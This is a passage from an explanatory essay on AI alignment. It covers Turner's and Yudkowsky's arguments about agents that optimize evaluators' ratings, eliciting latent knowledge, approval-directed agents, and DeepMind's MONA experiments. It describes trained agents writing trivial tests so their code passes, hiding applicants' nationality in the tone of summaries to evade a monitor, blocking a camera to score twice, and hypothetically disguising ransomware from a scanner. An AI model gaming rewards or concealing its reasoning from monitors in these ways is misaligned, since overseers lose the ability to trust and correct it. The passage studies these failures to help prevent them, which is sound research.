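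The danger is much greater if harmful plans look slightly better than good ones, which is quite likely in the vault. A real defence sometimes fails, so the predictor might give it a 97% chance of ending with a diamond on camera, while giving a picture taped in front of the lens a 99.9% chance. A system that picks the highest-scoring plan will then choose the picture whenever its search finds that plan. If one in 10,000 candidates is a plan like this, a search of 100 candidates has about a 1% chance of finding at least one. With 10,000 candidates the chance is 63%, and with a million it is almost certain.

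Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 against building any agent that aims to find the plan an evaluator scores highest. He started from the optimizer's curse. Every estimate contains some error, so the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. An agent that cares only about a plan's score, and not about whether the plan produces any diamonds, has a reason to look for such errors.

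He gives the example of a mother who can choose what her son will care about. She can make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. At first the son would act much the same either way.

Suppose she chooses evaluations. As the boy gets smarter, he works out that she has a crush on his gym teacher and rates plans a little higher if they keep him near the teacher. Later he discovers that writing certain marks on a blackboard and tilting his head makes his model of her return a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. A boy who cares about hard work has no reason to look for those marks.

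The boy doesn't have to trick his actual mother because he is optimizing his plans against a model of her judgement, so protecting the evaluator from physical interference wouldn't solve the problem. Turner thought it would arise for almost any goal, including planting flowers and playing tic-tac-toe, which suggested to him that the design is at fault. He also argued that in the vault, an agent looking for plans that make even an honest reporter say the diamond is safe will look for plans that the reporter gets wrong.

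His argument is about what a trained agent tries to do, so it applies to RLHF only if the training produces an agent that seeks high ratings.

### Yudkowsky's claim about human ratings

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster, Yudkowsky makes the related argument that people who rate an AI's behaviour make predictable errors. A system that learns to predict their ratings perfectly will therefore also learn where they give high scores by mistake. He concludes that if the system then maximizes those ratings perfectly, the raters will die.

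A better learner doesn't help here, for the same reason that a perfect human simulator still matches the 50 wrong labels. Like Turner's argument, though, this claim applies only to a system that seeks high ratings. Yudkowsky also says he doesn't consider any problem on the list impossible, given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a sceptic accepts that ratings are biased but asks why a slightly wrong reward should kill anyone. The other speaker replies that a small error everywhere would be fine, but ratings can be roughly right in familiar cases and wildly wrong elsewhere. Even in ordinary life, people's judgements of their own happiness are unreliable. A visitor to a theme park may spend 95% of the day in queues, yet queues may make up only about 30% of their memory of it.

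The defender expects a powerful system that pursues ratings to do something much worse, such as locking the raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button. The sceptic objects that training would penalize this, because raters would give the system a terrible score if it tried this in a simulation.

The defender answers that the system could learn a different lesson from that score. In the simulation, the people in the suits aren't the ones giving the rating, so the real raters outside can still rate the system poorly. After training, the system can put the real raters in the suits, and by the same logic, it now has a reason to do so. It doesn't need to have hidden anything or planned ahead during training, as long as it understood where its ratings came from.

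The sceptic wonders whether training would teach a system to pursue good ratings. A young system might learn that hurting people is bad long before it could model the rating process, and that lesson might last. For that to happen, the system has to generalize from "don't stab people" and "don't shoot people" to something like "respect people's bodies", but not all the way to "do whatever gets a good rating". That is fairly demanding, though people seem to learn morality in roughly this way. The claim that training produces a rating-seeker is stronger for a system that models its raters well from the start than for one that learns ordinary prohibitions first.

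### Fewer plans or better values

A system could avoid Turner's problem by considering fewer plans. He accepts that a person who chooses the best-looking of three research projects will rarely come to much harm.

A critic replied that where those plans come from also matters. If the system that produces the three candidates was trained on ratings of a million plans, much of the search took place during training, so all three might look good for bad reasons. A short list is safer if its plans resemble ones people have already tried, but that restriction rules out the new ideas that made the vault's system useful.

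Turner prefers agents that value the thing itself, like the boy who cares about hard work. Such an agent still evaluates plans, but it doesn't seek out mistakes in its own evaluation, though it can make them. One reader imagined that the hard-working boy reads some popular neuroscience, decides that surgery would make him less distractible, and asks a friend to operate on his brain.

The critic's main objection was that the mother still has to give her son the right values. Suppose people reward an agent for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds, which they mistook for real ones. The agent may come to value the pictures, and would then pursue them as hard as it would pursue a score. The robot hand shows how such a mistake can enter training. Turner answered that somewhat wrong values need not lead to disaster, since the agent isn't searching for their flaws. This answer is persuasive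 if the agent's values are only slightly distorted, but less so if it has learned to value pictures instead of diamonds.

They also disagreed about how secure an evaluator has to be. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train one that could withstand an equally capable agent. The critic thought it only had to be good enough that the particular agent couldn't find its errors. Neither had tested the two designs against each other, so they were largely guessing which would be easier to build.

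### Better-informed judges

An honest reporter would help with either design. Suppose it caught 99% of the harmful plans that look excellent. A million candidates would then contain one such plan on average instead of 100. There would still be a 63% chance that at least one remained, and a system that picks the highest score may well choose it. Better information is most useful when combined with a smaller search or an agent that isn't trying to fool the judge.

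In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year towards either a solution or a clear account of why the problem is hard. The Alignment Research Center ran a contest for proposals, and its *ELK prize results* describes one idea that uses pairs of worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers depend on what actually happened. But answers can differ between the worlds and still be wrong, so this reward alone wouldn't guarantee honesty.

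The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a different approach to the same problem, which is to look for unusual mechanisms inside the model. A prediction that the diamond will stay on camera would be suspicious if the model reached it in a different way from usual, even if nobody could put the reason into words. In 2024, Lang and colleagues still described eliciting latent knowledge as unsolved.

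In 2025, Liang and colleagues tested a narrower version of the question on real models by giving their shopping advisers a multiple-choice test. The results suggest that a model's knowledge can sometimes be recovered even after training has made its ordinary answers unreliable. But the researchers had chosen the product information themselves, so they knew what the model had been told. In 2026, METR had no known answers to check against for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it could report only what the agents seemed to be trying to do.

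## Approving each step of a plan without seeing its results

The vault's owner judged whole plans by their predicted results, and a large search could find plans whose predictions misled her. She could instead judge one action at a time, by whether it looks like a sensible next step. When researchers use this judgement directly as the reward for the action, they call it approval.

### Hugh and Arthur

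In 2014, Paul Christiano, who later worked on the vault problem, proposed building agents around approval. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the overseer is a person called Hugh and the agent is Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The ratings are hypothetical, so Hugh doesn't have to rate every action Arthur might take.

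Christiano expected mistakes in approval to do less harm than mistakes in a goal. A system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem from its users and to resist correction. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur just does careless work, and Hugh will probably notice. Arthur would also accept a change to his design if Hugh approved of it.

The drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the less able of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if Arthur could see better ones. Christiano hoped to start with simple agents and simple overseers and improve both together.

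Hugh's ratings also have to reflect risk. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh would instead give a detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge holds, Arthur takes the detour.

One reader objected that Arthur would find a sequence of actions whose description would brainwash Hugh into approving it. The reply was that this happens only if Arthur searches over whole sequences. If he compares single actions, he has far fewer candidates and can look only for one that Hugh would approve of.

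### Leaving out later rewards

Just over ten years later, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic (short-sighted) optimization with non-myopic approval". The method targets multi-step reward hacking, where a strategy earns a high reward through at least two steps, each necessary but not sufficient alone.

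Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action aᵢ in state sᵢ that maximizes

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ], summed over all later steps j

MONA chooses the action that maximizes

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Leaving out later rewards is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. The agent can still learn actions that help later, but only if the overseer expects them to help. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, describes the approval as a person's sense of whether an action is generally good.

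Suppose the agent at the clinic first chooses a rule for which patients count as inactive, then removes those patients from the waiting list. The overseer gives a strict rule 6 points and a loose one 4. Shortening the list then earns 2 points under the strict rule and 9 under the loose one. With γ = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning compares totals of 8 and 13 and picks the loose rule. MONA compares only the overseer's ratings, 6 and 4, and picks the strict rule. In the second step, the agent is still rewarded for shortening the list, but it can remove only the patients the strict rule counts as inactive. The overseer could rate the loose rule lower without knowing what it was for, because it didn't look like an improvement.

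RLHF for chatbots already works much like this, one reply at a time. MONA applies the same approach to every step of an agent's task and never adds up approvals from different steps, so the agent has no incentive to leave a patient on the trolley.

Theorem 3.1 in the paper uses a diagram, with arrows from each thing to whatever it affects, to identify which things an agent gains by influencing. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could raise its score by controlling that thing directly. In the diagram, this means a path runs from the agent's action through that thing to a reward that the training objective counts.

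Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and every later reward counts toward the objective. The agent therefore has a control incentive over all later states and rewards. Under MONA, it has this incentive only over the state its action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval. Its action may still change later states, but the objective doesn't depend on them.

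Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by convincing the overseer that an action will turn out well. The theorem also describes only what the training rewards, so a model that has picked up a character or a goal from elsewhere could still follow a harmful plan that this training never encouraged.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

In the first two experiments, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller language models, did tasks with two steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could influence training on the first step.

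The first task was to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write a program to solve it. A fixed copy of Gemini graded whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The reward for the program depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. The researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer who writes incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

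After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. When the task was to write a program that sorts a list, the agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The MONA agent earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on separate tests that neither agent had seen. The researchers trained ten agents with each method.

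Full marks for the tests were worth 0.1, and full marks for the program were worth 1. Suppose a varied set of tests earns 0.09 and the program passes 70% of them, for a total of 0.79. Ten copies of a trivial test earn 0.10 and the program passes them all, for a total of 1.10. Small penalties, such as one for long programs, would change these figures slightly. The ordinary agent gains 0.31 by cheating, nearly all of it from the second step.

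When the MONA agent writes its tests, it compares only 0.09 with 0.10, so on these numbers it too has a slight reason to prefer trivial tests. No part of its reward is for coverage. MONA removed most of the motive to cheat, but the agent presumably wrote varied tests because the original model tended to and training gave it little reason to stop.

In the second task, the agent summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that used only cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and one that used nationality could average 1. The researchers wanted the fairer agent,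 even though it would score lower.

The ordinary agent scored above 0.4 and almost never set off the monitor, because it conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. One applicant, a teacher, had $355 left each year after expenses. The agent described her debt-to-income ratio as very low when the application said she was Welsh, but stressed how little money she had left when an otherwise identical application said she was English.

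To check that nationality was affecting the decisions, the researchers changed it in each application but kept the correct answer the same. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score stayed at about 0.4, the best possible without using nationality.

The researchers also accidentally ran a version that rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid it in the tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid discussing nationality openly, which made a hidden signal easier to learn. If so, a model can learn to conceal its reasons even when nobody penalizes it for stating them.

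The third experiment uses a four-by-four grid containing two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, with a limit of 50 steps. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, so the agent should score only once. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. The table shows the totals if the intended route takes 10 steps and the hack takes 25. The designers' measure, which the agent doesn't see, subtracts 1 for the second box.

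| | Steps | Agent's total reward | Designers' measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores with one box | 10 | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Blocks the camera, then scores with both boxes | 25 | 2 − 0.25 = **1.75** | 1 − 1 − 0.25 = −0.25 |

Even if the hack took all 50 steps, it would earn 1.50, more than any intended route can. An agent that counts reward over the whole episode therefore always prefers the hack.

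For MONA, the researchers set the approval of each step to the total reward that an agent playing as intended would go on to earn from the resulting position. If the agent is 10 steps from scoring, a step towards the hole leaves 9 to go, so it earns −0.01 plus an approval of 0.91, or 0.90. A step towards blocking the camera might leave 11 to go, so it earns −0.01 + 0.89 = 0.88. A MONA agent therefore steps towards the hole. An agent that plans over the whole episode steps towards blocking the camera, because it gives up 0.02 now to gain 0.85 later.

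The researchers also tried settings between the two methods, in which the agent counted rewards for a fixed number of steps ahead and relied on the approval beyond that. Hacking became more common as they lengthened this horizon. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. In a version where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, the agent could look further ahead before it began to hack. Designers could choose a safe horizon if they knew how many steps the shortest hack would take, but they usually won't know that.

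MONA might have worked here only because the agents never found the hack. To rule this out, the researchers started training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behavior.

### Learning what the overseer would approve

The gridworld's approval came from a perfect solution to the intended task. No human overseer has such a solution for a real task. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced this approval with approval learned from examples.

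Heath, an independent researcher, first checked the original results. In the data the DeepMind team released, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and did the task as intended in 99.9%. These figures come from the team's own neural-network runs, so they aren't an independent replication, but Heath did rerun the simpler version, in which a program calculates the best moves directly.

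He then trained two small classifiers on examples of moves. One predicted the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

An agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack, so this is weak evidence of safety, as Heath also points out. His runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he mostly ran each setup once. With longer training, the agent might have become competent or started to hack. The run does show that the good result with perfect approval isn't guaranteed when a model has to learn the approval from examples.

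### The dispute over hindsight

Overseers' forecasts are often wrong, so it seems sensible to base approval on what actually happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They had a frozen model (one that no longer learns) read each summary and make the loan decision, then used the score for that decision as the approval for the summary.

The hacking came back when the agent learned to signal nationality through tone. The frozen model's decisions came to depend on this signal, even though nobody had trained that model to read it. A neutral summary can lead to an average score of at most about 0.4, while one that signals nationality can lead to up to 1. The team concluded that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on the action's real consequences.

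Liang and colleagues recommend almost the opposite, because training advisers on shoppers' first impressions had led them to mislead shoppers. Farquhar and colleagues reply that flattery and false advice are single-step hacks, which MONA doesn't claim to prevent. They would rather keep foresight feedback and give overseers better tools for spotting these hacks, because they think this will be safer for systems more capable than people.

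The two results are compatible because the experiments differ in whether people could judge the outcome correctly. A shopper can check her television once she has bought it. In the loan task, the outcome score was wrong by design because it rewarded decisions based on nationality, so seeing the outcome did not protect the overseer from that mistake.

The main safeguard in the shopping experiment was keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. That wouldn't help with the loans either, because the loan decision has to depend on the summary, and the agent exploited this dependence.

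| What the agent does | Approval before the result | Rating after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely tells a shopper that a television has 8K | Rewards the lie if she believes it | Penalizes it once she sees the television |
| Signals nationality in a loan summary | Gives no credit for the signal's effect on the decision | Rewards it, because the decision scores better |
| Blocks the camera to score twice | Doesn't reward blocking it | Rewards it if the rater sees only the score |
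| Plays a winning Go move that looks like a mistake | Penalizes it | Rewards it |

In practice, approval can depend on results to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce it, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer asks whether the action would help her finish the task herself.
2. She predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on. The team expects this to be the right choice in many cases, and its main experiments used this kind of approval.
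3. She asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market or a team of researchers.
4. She finishes the task herself, in a simulator or in reality, and bases her approval on the result.
5. She lets the agent finish the task in a simulator.
6. She lets the agent finish the task in reality and uses the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again.

Even the third option can go wrong. Traders in a prediction market might notice the signal in a loan summary and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would see only their favourable forecast and reward the agent without learning why the traders made it. The frozen-model experiment and the simulated purchases belong with the fourth option.

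Designers could combine the two kinds of feedback by using results to train the overseer instead of the agent. An overseer who had checked the results of a few hundred purchases would learn to distrust an adviser that calls every television suitable. She could then judge new advice before anyone acted on it, and the agent would never receive a reward for the result of its own action.

This helps only if the overseer understands why something worked. An overseer who had only noticed that gloomy summaries of English applicants tend to precede high-scoring decisions would start approving gloomy summaries, and the agent would learn the signal again, only more slowly. The combination therefore suits shops better than loans. People can safely learn from results when they can easily recognize a good one. Otherwise, the overseer will learn the same mistakes from the results that the agent would have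 learned.

### What MONA gives up

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the coding task, the agent could still write a program that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. The formula implies that a gridworld agent would push a second box into the hole if it found the camera already blocked and the box beside the hole, because the immediate reward is 1.

Designers therefore have to make each step small enough that the agent can't do anything unacceptable in a single step. For example, one database command can delete 280 patients from a waiting list. Splitting it into 280 separate deletions helps only if the overseer sees the pattern, because she will approve them all if each one looks routine.

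An agent could also still persuade the overseer, as the theorem implies. Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting an agent explain each action before the overseer judges it makes single-step hacking more likely. Plan C's phrase "validating the list" was such an explanation, and MONA would have rewarded it too.

MONA also discourages strategies whose value experts can't see in advance, which was Silver and Sutton's complaint about prejudgement. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that first looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Discouraging that move would have been a loss, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the reward may be wrong, the overseer may be unable to tell whether a baffling strategy is brilliant or a hack.

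In theory, the loss has a limit. If the overseer can predict exactly how well an expert would do from any position, an agent trained with MONA does at least as well as that expert, because it always takes the step that leaves the expert best placed. If the approval reflects the best possible play, the agent learns to play that way. A real overseer's predictions will be less accurate, so the result shows what good approval could achieve rather than what people will get in practice.

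Shortening the horizon also doesn't guarantee a safer or weaker agent. In a small problem in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead could also stumble on the first part of a long hack if that part earned a high reward by itself. The team thinks such an agent is much less dangerous than one that searches for long hacks.

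Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. They advise developers to monitor their agents more closely first, but explain why monitoring may stop working. Suppose developers train an agent to make money, and it discovers that it can send ransomware by email. A program that scans outgoing code catches the ransomware. If the developers then use the scanner's alarms as a penalty in ordinary training, a capable agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. MONA gives the agent no reason to learn this, because compressing the code doesn't look like a better step to the overseer, even if she has never thought of the trick.

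They would consider MONA sooner where developers can't tolerate even a few disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all. In their general advice, from early 2025, they assume that people can detect and fix reward hacking before it does catastrophic harm. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is consistent with that assumption, though people stopped it only after the break-in.

### Aiming at the plan instead of the outcome

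Training an agent one step at a time doesn't necessarily stop it from planning further ahead. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that to predict which action an overseer will approve of, an agent may have to work out its long-term consequences, as the overseer does. An overseer who wants results will also approve of steps that gain money or influence, so the agent may still learn to seek power. Ngo also pointed out that for any pattern of approval, some ordinary reward function would make the same behaviour optimal.

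Defenders of approval accept much of this but think mistakes do less damage. Suppose an overseer overrates a useless action by 0.1 points. An agent that compares single steps takes it only when the best alternative is less than 0.1 points better. An agent that adds up scores over 50 steps can collect 5 points by repeating the action, and may give up a lot of useful work for them. This argument is good for small errors but weaker for large ones, such as approving a single disastrous command.

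In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested a more ambitious version of the idea. He thought a system might plan very effectively while aiming mainly at properties of its plans, such as deference to the user, instead of outcomes in the world. At the clinic, the system could look for plans in which no patient loses a place without the manager's agreement. It could reject Plan B however short the plan made the list, whereas under a strict goal over world states, an action matters only for its results.

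Rohin Shah, who later helped develop MONA, summarized Yudkowsky's answer in an email to both men. According to the summary, Yudkowsky accepted that such systems are possible, since people could design a very wide range of minds. But he thought they would be difficult to build, because aims of this kind tend to weaken the reasoning about consequences that makes plans effective. He also thought the first human-level AI probably wouldn't be like this. In his reply, Yudkowsky corrected other parts of the summary but not this one.

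*Consequentialism & corrigibility*, written partly in response to the exchange, takes Yudkowsky to mean that powerful AIs will have preferences only about future states. It argues that having only such preferences is incompatible with letting people correct the AI. Wanting to be able to switch off an AI at any time, for example, is not a preference about a future state of the world. The essay argues that if people have preferences like this one, it would be foolish to build machines with preferences only about future states. It also sketches a paperclip maximizer that people could still correct.

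Yudkowsky also complained that hopeful proposals stay too abstract. He said their supporters imagine a helpful AI supplying the designs for molecular machines when asked how powerful it would be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. He wanted them to describe one system and answer both questions about it. The instructions for building molecular machines might run to megabytes, and no person could check what they were all for.

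Step-by-step approval is hard to apply when the overseer can't understand the agent's instructions. She can withhold approval, in which case the agent never learns to produce such instructions. If she instead approves them because the system has been right before, her approval no longer protects anyone. MONA's developers accept the first outcome as a drawback of the method. Yudkowsky would say that a system limited in this way is too weak to prevent somebody else from building a dangerous one.

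Shah was more hopeful. He thought many proposals that don't solve the problem still raise the level of intelligence at which AI becomes deadly. For example, if an AI only states plans and people carry them out, a plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for those people to see where it leads. He thought such measures had a reasonable chance of preventing a disaster until AI was capable enough to help make the world safe. Yudkowsky thought any system that could help that much would already be dangerous.
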